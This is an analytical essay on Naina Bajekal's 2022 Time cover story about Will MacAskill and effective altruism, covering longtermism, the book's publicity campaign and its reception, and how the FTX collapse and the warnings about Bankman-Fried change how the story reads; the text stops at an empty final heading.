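# Time's August 2022 cover story on Will MacAskill and effective altruism

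## What was the article, and how did it portray MacAskill and effective altruism?

*Want to Do More Good?* by Naina Bajekal (2022) profiles the Scottish philosopher William MacAskill and introduces general readers to effective altruism (EA), the research field and social movement he helped found. Effective altruists use evidence and reason to look for the best ways to help others, then try to act on what they find. The American news magazine Time published the article online on 10 August 2022 and made it a cover story that month. On 16 August MacAskill, then 35 and an associate professor at Oxford, published *What We Owe the Future*, a book arguing for longtermism, the view that people alive today should treat making the distant future go better as one of their main moral priorities. Bajekal described a movement that was growing fast and had recently become rich. One of the movement's two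 main donors was Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt three months after the article appeared.

### The issue and its author

The print edition was a double issue, which Time (2022) dated 22–29 August, and it had two covers. Peter Greenwood illustrated the cover for Bajekal's article, with the line "How to Do More Good". The international cover was Sabiha Çimen's photograph of two Afghan women, for a project on eight women who had fled the Taliban. Time's *Far from home*, the editor's letter for the issue, lists Bajekal among the people behind that project too. Inside the magazine her article was headlined "How to Do the Most Good", and the Hong Kong edition of Time (2022) listed it as "The Greater Good". The change from "more" to "most" may have been an accident of editing, but much of the article's argument depends on the difference.

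Bajekal, Time's executive editor, was not neutral about effective altruism, but she discloses this only in the third of the article's five parts, well into the portrait of MacAskill. As a student she had come across the career advice of 80,000 Hours, one of the movement's organisations, after a year at a nonprofit had put her off a career in international development. In 2014, just out of university and starting an internship at Time, she took the 10% pledge, a promise to give at least a tenth of one's income to highly effective charities. By 2022 she was giving about 15% of her pretax income, mostly to charities that effective altruists recommend. She had never attended an EA event or met any of the leading figures before she began reporting the story, and she liked the movement's ideas more than its members. The typical member, a white man in his twenties with a degree, was not one of "my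 people". She therefore had no friendships to protect, but readers who want to know whether the movement's main practical rule is sound should know that she had already accepted it and followed it for eight years.

### The movement as Bajekal explains it

By his own account, MacAskill arrived at Oxford for graduate work in philosophy with plenty of moral urgency and no outlet for it. There he met Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher who had pledged to give away more than half of his future earnings and wanted others to do something similar. In 2009 the two launched Giving What We Can, which runs the 10% pledge. MacAskill wrote in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019) that over 3,500 people had taken the pledge, and Bajekal reported more than 7,000 three years later. In 2011 MacAskill and another Oxford graduate, Benjamin Todd, founded 80,000 Hours to advise people on careers that do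 good. Its name refers to the hours in an average working life. The Centre for Effective Altruism followed in 2012 as an umbrella organization for both. Its founders expected it to be a legal entity without a public face, and they chose its name by vote after considering such terms as "rational altruism" and "good maximizers".

The early advice that people questioned most was earning to give, which meant taking a highly paid job, in finance for example, and donating much of the income. Time's short 2015 item *How to Do Well When You Do Good* gives the example of Greg Lewis, a British doctor who considered moving to practise in a poor country, where he thought he might save four lives a year. If he stayed at home, worked toward a salary of $200,000 and gave up to half of it to a charity that provides antimalarial bed nets, he could save dozens. In *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015), a review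 of MacAskill's first book, *Doing Good Better*, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan reports MacAskill's estimate that $3,400 spent on bed nets saves a life. At that rate, $100,000 a year would save about 29 lives annually.

The case for earning to give depends largely on what would happen otherwise. Rich countries have plenty of doctors, so one more adds little, and if Lewis did not go abroad, someone else might take the post, but nobody else was going to donate his salary. MacAskill once also used the assumption that someone else will fill any job one turns down to excuse harmful careers. By 2015, Srinivasan reports, he and his colleagues had backed away from this and accepted that they could not judge the alternatives so easily, and there is good economic reason to think that going into banking adds to the number of bankers. Bajekal mentions in parentheses that 80,000 Hours now puts less weight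 on earning to give.

Effective altruists choose between causes by asking how much good could come of working on a problem (importance, or scale), how solvable it is (tractability), and how little money and effort already goes to it (neglectedness). Neglectedness matters because an extra dollar or hour usually achieves more on a problem that few people are working on. In *Doing Good Better*, MacAskill relies on the quality-adjusted life-year to measure scale, counting a year in full health as 1 and a year of blindness as 0.4. Such numbers are less certain than they look. Srinivasan points out that dialysis patients rate a year of their own lives at 0.56, while people who do not need dialysis guess 0.39. Causes chosen this way can seem unrelated. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna mainly funded, worked on South Asian air quality,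 farm animals and the risks of advanced AI.

### The portrait of MacAskill

Bajekal opens in a grocery store thirteen years earlier, where MacAskill is agonising over whether buying a cheaper breakfast cereal for a year would free up enough money to save somebody's life. It probably wouldn't have, since at $3,400 a life he would have had to save about $65 a week. Bajekal uses the anecdote sympathetically, to introduce a man who has since learned to live with such questions. He is cheerful and just back from a week's surfing, and he insists that he cares about many things for their own sake, whatever they add to the greater good.

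MacAskill lives on £26,000 a year. He and Ord have taken the Further Pledge, which is stricter than the 10% pledge and commits them to donating everything they earn above a set sum. In 2015, Srinivasan gave MacAskill's limit as £20,000, though prices have risen since then. The proceeds of his new book go to the movement's own charitable funds.

His surroundings are less austere. The Centre for Effective Altruism began in the basement of a real estate office, where about a dozen people ate bread and hummus for lunch. Bajekal meets him at Trajan House, a glass-walled building in Oxford with a small gym, weekly yoga, a nap room and vegan catering. MacAskill sometimes misses the basement. He defends the comforts as good for productivity and well-being, and says that he and his colleagues do not want "obscene luxury". Bajekal contrasts the two offices but does not press him. His defence may well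 be right, but it could justify almost any perk, because it is hard to measure how much a nap room helps the world's poor.

MacAskill has thought about how movements go wrong. He tells Bajekal that people used liberalism to justify colonial atrocities and that Stalin exploited Marx and Engels's concern for the working class. He also worries about depending on billionaires, though he spends much of his time trying to persuade them to give differently. Part of his remedy is for the people who set the movement's tone to show that they take their obligations seriously. Keeping his own pledge also reassures him that he has not drifted from his values. He supposes that if he still gives the money away, he must still be a good person. This is a weak safeguard, because a person could keep the pledge to the letter while drifting badly in everything else. A cap on income is good evidence that he is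 not in it for the money, but it is no evidence that his judgement about causes or people is still sound.

### How much should one give up?

The cover story centres on how much comfort people should give up for what may be very large gains to society, a question Bajekal calls impossible to answer. She traces its modern form to the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer and his 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence and Morality". Singer argues that if you pass a child drowning in a shallow pond, you ought to wade in, even if it ruins your clothes. He then argues that distance makes no moral difference, so if the price of a new outfit would save a child far away, you ought to go without the outfit.

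The reasoning doesn't stop after one outfit, because there is always another child. Srinivasan points out that a cinema ticket, a second pair of shoes or a drink at the pub may therefore be morally unacceptable. Bajekal shows what it is like to believe this through Julia Wise, one of the movement's first significant donors and later an employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism. In her twenties, Wise wept over a $4 candy apple because the money might have gone to a bed net. She held herself to that standard before she met any effective altruists, and she says that finding like-minded people and thinking harder about which problems to work on eased the strain. She still finds Singer's arguments compelling but thinks obligation is a poor motive in the long run. That is sensible advice on how to keep going, but it doesn't answer the argument about the pond.

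MacAskill does not reject the argument either. He tells Bajekal that pure moral philosophy leads to the conclusion that someone with his privileges should sacrifice everything he can, and that his difficulty is how to believe that and not "go completely insane". Ord (2014) is firmer. In *Global poverty and the demands of morality*, he holds that utilitarianism is right to demand a great deal, and that every plausible moral theory must match its demands. Yet the two men framed Giving What We Can as an invitation. MacAskill says EA makes no moral demands. It tries to find out how a given amount of money or time can do the most good, and leaves the amount to the giver. These positions are compatible if the project is kept separate from its founders' convictions. But Bajekal quotes Ord's friendly "come join us" without his stricter view, so a reader could think his view is less demanding than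 it is.

Srinivasan doubts that there is any stable ground here. If EA requires people to do the most good they can, it is as radical as Singer and would overturn most people's lives. If it merely asks them to make things better, then every decent person already agrees, and the movement has no fresh moral insight to offer. (Time's two English headlines, "more good" on the cover and "the most good" inside, take one side each.)

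In the cover story, Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, tells Bajekal in reply, "You can have a lot of impact without becoming a radical ascetic." Americans give about 2% of their disposable income on average. A norm of giving 10%, directed to causes that bring the giver no immediate emotional reward, is well above what ordinary decency requires but still leaves room for a comfortable life.

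This refutes the charge that EA is only decency under a new name. Most decent people do not give a tenth of their income to strangers based on cost-effectiveness estimates, and if college-educated Americans did, as Berger says, far fewer children would die. But he gives no reason to stop at a tenth. If a bed net matters more than a candy apple to someone giving away 9% of their income, it presumably still does at 11%.

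MacAskill had already helped to write a better reply. *Giving isn't demanding* (2018), which he wrote with Andreas Mogensen and Ord, defends the "very weak principle of sacrifice", which holds that most middle-class people in affluent countries morally ought to use at least 10% of their income to improve the lives of others effectively. Someone who thinks Singer asks far too much can accept this principle because it requires so little, and someone who agrees with Singer can accept it and go further. It gives Berger's norm a justification, although it leaves open where above that minimum duty ends. It is also a moral demand, although MacAskill says that EA makes none.

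Bajekal leaves out a complaint of Srinivasan's that is more basic than the objection that effective altruism demands too much. Suppose a bereaved friend needs your company for a few hours, which you could instead spend earning money for bed nets. A strict maximiser should earn the money. A moderate who has done enough good elsewhere may stay. Srinivasan thinks both miss the reason for staying, which is that the person in distress is your friend. The closest the cover story comes to an answer is MacAskill's example that if you can save one person from drowning or ten from a burning building, you should not choose the one because drowning happens to be your passion. The example is hard to fault as a criticism of rich donors who pick causes by taste, but it involves only strangers. MacAskill seems to have felt the force of Srinivasan's point in his own life. He tells Bajekal that at the wedding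 of his best friend from school, he realised he was not among the groomsmen because he had let the friendship lapse.

The political objection is that EA is too comfortable with existing power, and that individuals should not have to repair what whole societies have broken. MacAskill partly agrees. He points to effective altruists' policy work, but he thinks well-off people can also use the objection as an excuse, and he adds that society, governments and corporations all consist of individuals. He wants the movement to work on both institutions and individual action. He has the stronger argument about personal duty, because if a government should have rescued the child in the pond and did not, the child still needs rescuing. His remark about individuals adds little, because one can know that a ministry consists of people and have no idea how to influence it. His only answer to the charge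 about power is the policy work.

Srinivasan makes that charge more carefully. She grants that effective altruists have no reason in principle to rule out even an anti-capitalist revolution, and MacAskill, in his 2019 chapter, likewise rejects the idea that EA in principle ignores systemic change. They differ over what the method can handle. In *Doing Good Better*, MacAskill calculates that a politically ambitious Oxford student of philosophy, politics and economics has historically had about a one-in-thirty chance of entering Parliament, and he estimates the expected value of her trying at £8 million. Nobody has comparable figures for a would-be revolutionary. Where effective altruists lack such figures, they have to rely on the same judgement as everyone else, and in politics they soon reach that point. This seems to be a real limit on the method, though it is no argument against giving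 to malaria charities in the meantime.

### Longtermism and the abolition of slavery

Bajekal's article includes all three premises of the case for longtermism: future people count morally, there may be very many of them, and people alive today can affect how their lives go. She reaches the first by extending Singer's moral premise from distance in space to distance in time. If people thousands of miles away matter, so do people thousands or even millions of years in the future. MacAskill adds that present political and economic incentives leave future people uniquely powerless.

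Bajekal writes of potentially trillions of people still to come. Numbers that large can outweigh everything else in a calculation, as Srinivasan had shown using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that the future population could reach 10^52 if humans master interstellar travel and the uploading of minds to computers. If that estimate has a 1% chance of being correct, a project that lowers the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point has an expected gain of 10^52 × 10^-2 × 10^-20, or 10^30 lives, far more than the number of people now living. Srinivasan takes the result as a warning that the method can be made to yield whatever its users would like to hear.

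The cover story includes none of this arithmetic, and Bajekal portrays a milder MacAskill than it would suggest. He sees an argument for a small movement "going all in on one thing", but he favours a range of causes and feels better about work that is good in both the short and the long term. His donations that year included one to a project against childhood lead exposure. Bajekal reports that some members fear the movement will neglect urgent suffering. The article does not say what MacAskill would do when short-term and long-term good conflict, which is the only case where the trillions make a difference.

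Bajekal uses history to discuss the remaining premise, that people today can affect the far future. MacAskill's desk holds portraits of Mozi, the ancient Chinese philosopher of impartial concern; Benjamin Lay, an early Quaker opponent of slavery; and Irena Sendler, who rescued Jews during the Second World War. Quakers in Germantown made the first public protest against African American slavery in 1688. Britain abolished slavery in its empire in 1833, the United States some decades later, and Saudi Arabia only in 1962. MacAskill calls abolition perhaps the best moral change ever and stresses that it took almost three hundred years. This history leads him to prefer gradual progress to revolution, and to hope that an idea with few supporters today may shape the lives of people born centuries from now.

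Abolition is good evidence that moral change can last and can start small, but it is weaker evidence for longtermism in particular. The Germantown Quakers were protesting against the suffering of people alive in 1688, and they needed no theory about later generations to do it. Lay's portrait is also on the desk because his side won, while reformers whose ideas died out or turned out badly have no portraits there. MacAskill's own remark about Marx, Engels and Stalin gives an example of ideas that spread far and did harm. Bajekal finishes with the good future that MacAskill imagines, in which a life could be as good as one's very best days a hundred or a thousand times over. She admits that she does not know how to ensure that what people do now will turn out for the better, but decides that it seems worth trying.

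## How was the article received before FTX collapsed?

Effective altruists, including MacAskill, liked the cover story very much. Critics outside the movement rarely discussed it on its own, and instead treated it as part of the extensive publicity for *What We Owe the Future*.

### The press campaign

In the spring of 2022, MacAskill's team first asked effective altruists to preorder his book, *What We Owe The Future*. The page *What We Owe The Future EA April pre order campaign* offered anyone who did so a chance to discuss the book with MacAskill over Zoom. *Announcing What We Owe The Future* advised people whose followers were mostly outside the movement to wait until closer to the launch to promote it, since the public rarely buys a book months before it comes out.

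Coverage aimed at the general public came in August. On the 8th, two days before Time put Bajekal's article online, the New Yorker published *The reluctant prophet of effective altruism*, a long profile of MacAskill by Lewis-Kraus (2022). MacAskill's essay "The Case for Longtermism" took up the front page of a Sunday opinion section in the New York Times, and he adapted his book again for the BBC, Foreign Affairs and The Atlantic. In Vox, Dylan Matthews explained how effective altruism had grown from a niche movement into a billion-dollar force. MacAskill also talked to Sam Harris, Ezra Klein, Tim Ferriss, Tyler Cowen and at least a dozen other podcast hosts.

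On 27 September MacAskill appeared on The Daily Show, where Trevor Noah remarked on how many billionaires had embraced his ideas. MacAskill replied that extra money makes little difference to the very rich, and the audience applauded. Effective altruists discussed his performance in the online thread *William MacAskill The Daily Show* (2022). One asked whether people from outside the British Isles could follow his accent. Another objected that there were limits to engineering a person "into the perfect PR machine", and recalled from the New Yorker profile that MacAskill had asked friends whether dental surgery would make him a more appealing public figure.

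The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review* (2022), joked that the real purpose of writing a book is to justify a public relations campaign, and that by this standard "Will MacAskill is the greatest English writer since Shakespeare." He attributed the success to a well-funded, well-organised movement that had decided to make longtermism famous. There was so much coverage that Alexander could list eight outlets that had featured MacAskill or his book without mentioning Time's cover story.

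In *Selling "longtermism"*, Torres (2022), a philosopher who studies the ethics of human extinction, called the coverage, including Time's story, a "media blitz" and warned readers that they were getting a version of longtermism designed to win them over. The best evidence for this is a 2019 post for effective altruists in which MacAskill compared two definitions. The weaker one defines longtermism as a particular concern with making the long run go well, and the stronger one as the view that long-run outcomes are what we should be *most* concerned about. MacAskill thought the stronger view was probably right, but he chose the weaker definition because many members of the public, policymakers and business leaders find it attractive, and he thought that persuading them of it would achieve most of what longtermists want.

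Torres makes a similar complaint about digital people, meaning conscious minds that run on computers. MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves estimated in a 2021 paper that the Milky Way could hold some 10^45 of them, but MacAskill leaves them out of the book. He told a questioner on Reddit that he had run out of space, but Torres suspects that MacAskill thought the idea would put readers off.

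MacAskill explained his choice of definition in public, so it is hard to call it concealment, and an introduction can honestly start with the claim most people will accept. Still, the 2019 post shows more clearly than the cover story which he would put first when short-term and long-term good conflict.

### The $10 million claim

Torres (2022) also put the book's promotional budget at roughly $10 million, though only after FTX had failed. The figure appeared that November in *What "longtermism" gets wrong about climate change*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. A month later, in Truthdig's *The Grift Brothers*, Torres attributed it to an unnamed person "with direct knowledge of the matter", who said that MacAskill had hired several PR firms, one of them for $12,000 a month, and that his team had "floated" a ceiling of $10 million, thanks partly to financial support from Dustin Moskovitz.

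The fuller account is also weaker, because the $10 million was a ceiling that somebody suggested, and it may never have been adopted as a budget or spent in full. The only actual price in the story is a firm's fee of $12,000 a month, or $144,000 a year. At that rate, about seventy firms would have had to work for a full year to use up $10 million. Advertising can cost far more than publicists, so the campaign may have cost millions, but Torres gives no evidence that it did.

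Moskovitz's grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, did fund activities connected with the book. It recommended $80,500 for an essay contest about the book, and two grants, of $75,617 and $37,128, to reimburse student organisers who bought copies for reading groups. None of this $193,245 was for the press campaign. Open Philanthropy also recommended $38,350 to promote Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and a $60,859 contract with Brian Christian to promote *The Alignment Problem*. Ten million dollars would be more than 160 times the value of Christian's contract. But Open Philanthropy mentions on its page about that contract that it does not usually publish such agreements, and Moskovitz could have paid for publicity in other ways, so the lack of a published grant counts only slightly against Torres.

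Another accusation in Torres's Bulletin article was disputed, which is a further reason to want a second source. Torres wrote that MacAskill had thanked five climate experts whom he had never consulted. John Halstead, who had worked on the book's climate research, replied in *A letter to the Bulletin of Atomic Scientists* that the team had consulted four of the five, and had credited the fifth by mistake after that person proved too busy to give feedback. The Bulletin declined to issue a correction, saying that its editor's note gave readers balance. Halstead did not mention the budget. Someone may once have proposed spending $10 million, but there is almost no evidence that MacAskill's team spent that much.

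### What effective altruists thought

TW123 linked to the article on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, the day it came out (*Cover story on EA in Time magazine*, 2022), and thought it "very cool" that Bajekal had taken the 10% pledge. Most of the replies were warm. Abby Hoskin, who was used to journalists hinting that EA is a cult or mocking awkward technologists, thought Bajekal had taken the ideas seriously and described the people accurately. David Nash thought it helped that Bajekal had known about EA since 2013. A university organiser, henryj, gave some of the credit to MacAskill's publicists.

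Nash was probably right that familiarity made the article more accurate. But these readers were judging how fairly Bajekal had treated people like them, and nobody in the thread asked whether her pledge had also made her too gentle.

A reader called Michael compared two passages in the article. Bajekal writes that nobody can scale up the care they feel for one human being by a thousand or a million, but MacAskill later tells her to imagine a life as good as her very best days, a thousand times over. If care has a limit, Michael asked, why wouldn't wellbeing have one too? He suggested that Bajekal is talking about how strongly people can feel while MacAskill is talking about how good a life can be, and that MacAskill might only mean a life with many more excellent days. That last reading works rather well. Someone who has had thirty such days would need 30,000 of them, which is about 82 years,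 or an ordinary long life in which every day is as good as the best ones.

Another reader, Linch, defended a more ambitious reading, in which present-day humans may be incapable of either kind of scaling but their descendants may be able to change that. This reading is consistent, but it means that the "you" in MacAskill's sentence can't refer to Time's readers in 2022.

MacAskill was delighted, tweeting that Bajekal's piece "perfectly captures the essence of effective altruism" as he felt it in his heart and bones. When the book came out on 16 August, he invited questions on the Forum, and someone asked whether he saw himself as a representative of longtermism or as an independent scholar. He said he had really struggled with this. He did not think he represented anyone but himself, and he worried about entrenching the idea that there is a single EA view to represent. But he knew that people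 saw him as a representative anyway, and he expected the New Yorker and Time profiles to strengthen that impression. He was deciding case by case and asked for advice.

MacAskill unhelpfully encouraged his followers to see him as the representative of effective altruism when he tweeted that a profile of him had captured the essence of the movement.

### The sceptics

Lewis-Kraus covered much of the same ground more skeptically for the New Yorker. Time's online headline suggested that the movement might have the answer, while the New Yorker's subheading asked whether MacAskill's followers, now fretting about runaway AI, had "seen our threats clearly, or lost their way". Lewis-Kraus spent a week in Oxford about a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, heard almost nothing about the war, and could see how comforting it might be to think about the end of the world instead. Devin Kalish, who had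 praised both articles in the Forum thread, thought that idea was unfair, because worry about AI had given some people serious mental health problems and driven others out of the movement.

Lewis-Kraus quoted Carla Zoe Cremer, a research scholar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who complained that effective altruists suddenly had to listen to three-hour podcasts with Sam Bankman-Fried "because he's the one with all the money". Cremer said people seemed to assume that someone who was good at crypto must be good at public policy. Kalish replied that the podcast, run by 80,000 Hours, is mainly about careers, and that Bankman-Fried was by far the most successful example of earning to give. Kalish added that listeners could reasonably want to know the priorities of one of the field's biggest new funders, and that three hours is a normal length for an episode.

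That is a good defence of the podcast, but it does not fully answer Cremer's complaint that Bankman-Fried got a hearing because of his money, on subjects he had no special knowledge of. Kalish partly concedes this in the point about big funders' priorities. Cremer also had her own reasons to worry about funders. According to Torres, Cremer and the political scientist Luke Kemp had written a paper in 2021 criticising the "techno-utopian approach" to existential risk, and senior scholars had warned them that they could lose EA funding if they criticised central figures. Cremer later took her concerns to MacAskill and, according to the New Yorker, felt that he "had listened perfunctorily and done nothing".

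In Time, MacAskill himself raised the danger of depending on billionaires, which made him look thoughtful. Lewis-Kraus's article at least included Cremer's view of him, though she may have judged him too harshly after one meeting.

*Inside effective altruism* (2022), published in MIT Technology Review on 17 October, came from further outside the movement. It noted the "flurry of mainstream media coverage" and called EA a conservative project that leaves decisions to a small set of technocrats. Farhad Ebrahimi, whose foundation funds groups working on climate change, asked why donors don't give communities the money to set their own priorities, and said EA's approach seemed "very 'benevolent dictator'" to him. Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher, found it very strange to conclude, while people are starving, that working on artificial general intelligence does the most good.

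The magazine's stronger argument concerns accountability. The charity evaluator GiveWell calculated that it had directed over $187 million to malaria nets and medication in 2021 and saved more than 36,000 lives, about one for every $5,200. Others can check and dispute such an estimate, as researchers have done with the study behind GiveWell's support for deworming. Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments by June 2022, but the fund did not explain on its website what success would look like. That made the grants hard to judge by the kind of evidence that had given EA its reputation, though it does not show that they were bad. The magazine also interviewed David Callahan, who writes about philanthropy and called the movement's early focus on measurement a much-needed counterweight to the inefficient giving of the very rich.

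### Did it win anyone over?

MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* sold well. Its publisher advertises it as an instant New York Times bestseller, and it was 52nd on Amazon's list around publication day. Some of these sales came from the movement itself, whose members had ordered copies for months. MacAskill also posted links to different booksellers in different places, because sales spread across several shops help a book onto the bestseller lists. The sales are therefore better evidence of good organisation than of public curiosity.

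There are a few anecdotes about awareness of EA. In the thread that TW123 started, henryj reported asking students outside a dining hall whether they had heard of it. Fewer than about 10% had, which gives a rough baseline for one university when the cover story appeared. Another reader wrote on 13 August that two acquaintances had asked about EA after coming across it elsewhere. Those conversations had happened about a week earlier, so they probably came before Bajekal's article.

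Even a jump in pledges or web traffic that month would be weak evidence of the cover story's effect, because the New Yorker profile and the book both came out within a week of it and MacAskill was on podcasts throughout. To separate the article's effect, someone would have had to ask new pledgers where they first heard of effective altruism.

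## What did FTX's collapse change in how the article reads?

Bajekal attributed effective altruism's growth largely to its new money, nearly half of which belonged to Bankman-Fried. Her figures were out of date within three months. FTX's bankruptcy also gave readers a reason to reread several of MacAskill's remarks that had sounded like ordinary caution in August 2022.

### The figures

Using Bloomberg's estimates, Bajekal put Bankman-Fried's fortune at $12.8 billion and Moskovitz's at $13.8 billion, and both men had committed to giving most of their money away. Bankman-Fried held 48% of the combined $26.6 billion, a sum that Bajekal said far surpassed the endowments of the Ford Foundation ($16 billion) and the Rockefeller Foundation ($6.3 billion). But the two donors could still lose their fortunes before giving them away, whereas a foundation already owns its endowment. After FTX failed,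 Moskovitz's fortune alone was smaller than Ford's endowment, even at the August valuation.

The yearly grants show more clearly who depended on whom. Foundations aligned with EA gave more than $600 million in 2021, roughly four times as much as five years earlier, and Open Philanthropy gave more than $440 million of that. About a third of Open Philanthropy's money went to global health and development, and 28%, or roughly $123 million, went to longtermist work, including biosecurity and building the EA community.

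Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and committed more than $130 million in its first four months, mostly to longtermist causes. That matched a whole year of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants. At those rates, Bankman-Fried would have supplied about three-quarters of the two funders' combined longtermist giving. His money mattered most to longtermism, the cause that MacAskill's new book was written to promote. Funding for the bed nets that Bajekal used to explain effective altruism never depended on him as heavily.

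### The bankruptcy and the courts

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's team resigned that week, and MacAskill posted tweets condemning what had happened. He wrote that he had trusted Bankman-Fried, and that if Bankman-Fried had lied and misused customers' money, "he betrayed me, just as he betrayed his customers". He also described his "self-hatred for falling for this deception".

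A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison in 2024. Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders, as Neumeister reported in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (2026). The appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026, finding that Bankman-Fried had spent customers' funds on real estate, political contributions and investments while assuring them that their money was safe. He applied for a presidential pardon that week, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026).

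In September, Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court to review his conviction and an order to forfeit $11.02 billion. The government's response was due on 16 November, and as of late October the court had not set a date for deciding whether to take the case, EconoTimes reported in *Bankman-Fried's $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026).

Most customers with approved claims have got their money back, at least in dollars. FTX (2026) announced a fifth payout, of about $900 million, for 31 July 2026, which brought the total for customers to 105% of their approved claims. But the bankruptcy court valued those claims at prices from 11 November 2022, so customers missed the later rise in cryptocurrencies. Part of the money came from FTX's early stake in the AI company Anthropic, which the newsletter writer Molly White notes became very valuable after the exchange failed.

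Bankman-Fried had wanted to tell the jury that his investments were sound and that people would eventually be repaid in full. The appeals court held that this would not have helped him, because customers were victims of fraud from the moment he moved their money to Alameda Research, his trading firm, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money" (quoted in ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court*, 2026). His defence was an argument from results, and readers who have just read an article about maximising good results may find it tempting. But the customers had not agreed to the risk, and one lucky investment does not change that.

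Some of the lost money had already reached the movement. Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity for the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, which was everything its British and American branches had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Zach Robinson, the American branch's chief executive, explained this in *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* (2023).

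### What MacAskill had been told

On 15 March 2023 Time published a very different article about the same people, *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*. The reporter, Charlotte Alter, interviewed seven people and examined documents from the period. She found that at least three people had cautioned MacAskill about Bankman-Fried in 2018 and 2019. Her evidence was emails and interviews with four people who knew of the conversations.

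The warnings came from a dispute at Alameda. Bankman-Fried had started the firm in 2017 with Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and they planned to give half its profits to EA causes. In April 2018 Mac Aulay and three other managers confronted him. They had prepared a document accusing him of "gross negligence", misreporting numbers and concealing poor performance from investors. "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain," they wrote. They offered to buy him out, he refused, and they resigned along with about half of the firm's 30 employees.

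Mac Aulay and others complained to MacAskill, to Nick Beckstead, who later ran the Future Fund, and to Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. They said Bankman-Fried was dishonest, had taken full ownership of the firm despite promising otherwise, and had inappropriate relationships with subordinates.

Most of Alter's sources were anonymous because they feared retaliation or being drawn into Bankman-Fried's legal troubles. Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer who gave her name, said that MacAskill "basically took Sam's side" in a call with Mac Aulay in late 2018. Bouscal heard about the call from Mac Aulay, a close friend, right after it ended, so her account is better evidence of how Mac Aulay felt than of what MacAskill said. The emails are stronger evidence. In one, someone told other senior figures that they had taken their doubts about Bankman-Fried's honesty directly to MacAskill,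 who had dismissed them as "rumor". Bankman-Fried left the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2019.

MacAskill continued to support Bankman-Fried. During Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022, MacAskill offered to introduce Musk to Bankman-Fried, whom he called "my collaborator". Musk asked whether he vouched for him, and MacAskill answered, "Very much so!" The Future Fund gave away more than $160 million in its brief existence, and about $33 million of that, roughly a fifth, went to organisations connected to MacAskill. Longview Philanthropy, which he advised, received $17.9 million, the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford $1.2 million, and the Centre for Effective Altruism $13.9 million, about half of the $28 million annual budget that Bajekal had reported.

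Bankman-Fried also hosted the launch dinner for *What We Owe the Future*, at a vegan restaurant in New York where the tasting menu costs $438 a head. MacAskill's first book put the cost of saving a life at $3,400, which is about the price of eight of those meals. The dinner is hard to reconcile with MacAskill's remark to Bajekal, a few weeks earlier, about avoiding "obscene luxury", although a dinner that brings in a large donor could easily justify its price.

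In the middle of Alter's account, just after the exchange with Musk, Time's editors placed a "Read More" link to Bajekal's cover story. Bajekal writes that Bankman-Fried chose a high-earning career after meeting MacAskill in 2012, while Alter dates the meeting to 2013, when Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The year matters little, because in both versions MacAskill persuaded Bankman-Fried as a student to earn to give, and Bankman-Fried became the movement's second-largest donor.

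### The replies

None of the people who complained in 2018 and 2019 told Alter that they had warned of a specific crime. Former Alameda employees said there was no "smoking gun" and that nobody could have foreseen fraud on this scale. Prosecutors date the fraud from 2019, so the earliest warnings came before it began. But the former staff claimed that the later problems were of the same kind as those they had reported: missing records, weak controls and a chief executive who misled people.

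MacAskill declined to answer Time's questions while a law firm was investigating, and gave his account in 2024. He said he had heard people call Bankman-Fried reckless and a poor manager, and that in hindsight this foreshadowed what happened. At the time, he thought the split at Alameda was a dispute about whether the firm was well run. Those who left had expected it to fail, and when it and FTX flourished, he concluded that they had been mistaken or that Bankman-Fried had matured. He added that some of them had later traded on FTX themselves. His account of how his concern faded is believable, but a firm's success is poor evidence that its founder is honest, and Mac Aulay had questioned Bankman-Fried's honesty as well as his competence.

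The law firm, Mintz, had finished the investigation commissioned by Effective Ventures in September 2023. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud. Halperin (2023), writing as one of the investigators, confirmed this result and noted that it agreed with trial testimony from three of Bankman-Fried's associates that only they and he had known.

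The finding is credible, but it settles a charge that Time had not made. Alter reported that leaders ignored signs of bad character. The public learned nothing about that from Mintz, because Effective Ventures published no further details. Robinson cited confidentiality and legal privilege, and accepted that knowledge of a crime was not the only concern. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, also cleared the British branch. Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the commission's finding that the trustees had "acted diligently and quickly" to protect the charity. That finding concerns the trustees' conduct after the collapse, so it too leaves open how good their judgement was beforehand.

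Rebecca Kagan, who had left the charity's board in 2023, thought the mistakes were extensive and that nobody had dealt with them. She wrote that leaders had ignored warning signs and promoted Bankman-Fried as a good person. Under her post, *Quick update on leaving the board of EV*, one commenter replied that rumour mills are bad at detecting fraud, since clear proof of fraud would no longer be called a rumour. That is a fair defence against the charge that MacAskill should have known about the stolen money. It is a weaker defence of his message to Musk, because someone who has heard only conflicting rumours about a man's honesty can decline to vouch for him without accusing him of anything.

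### Three remarks reread

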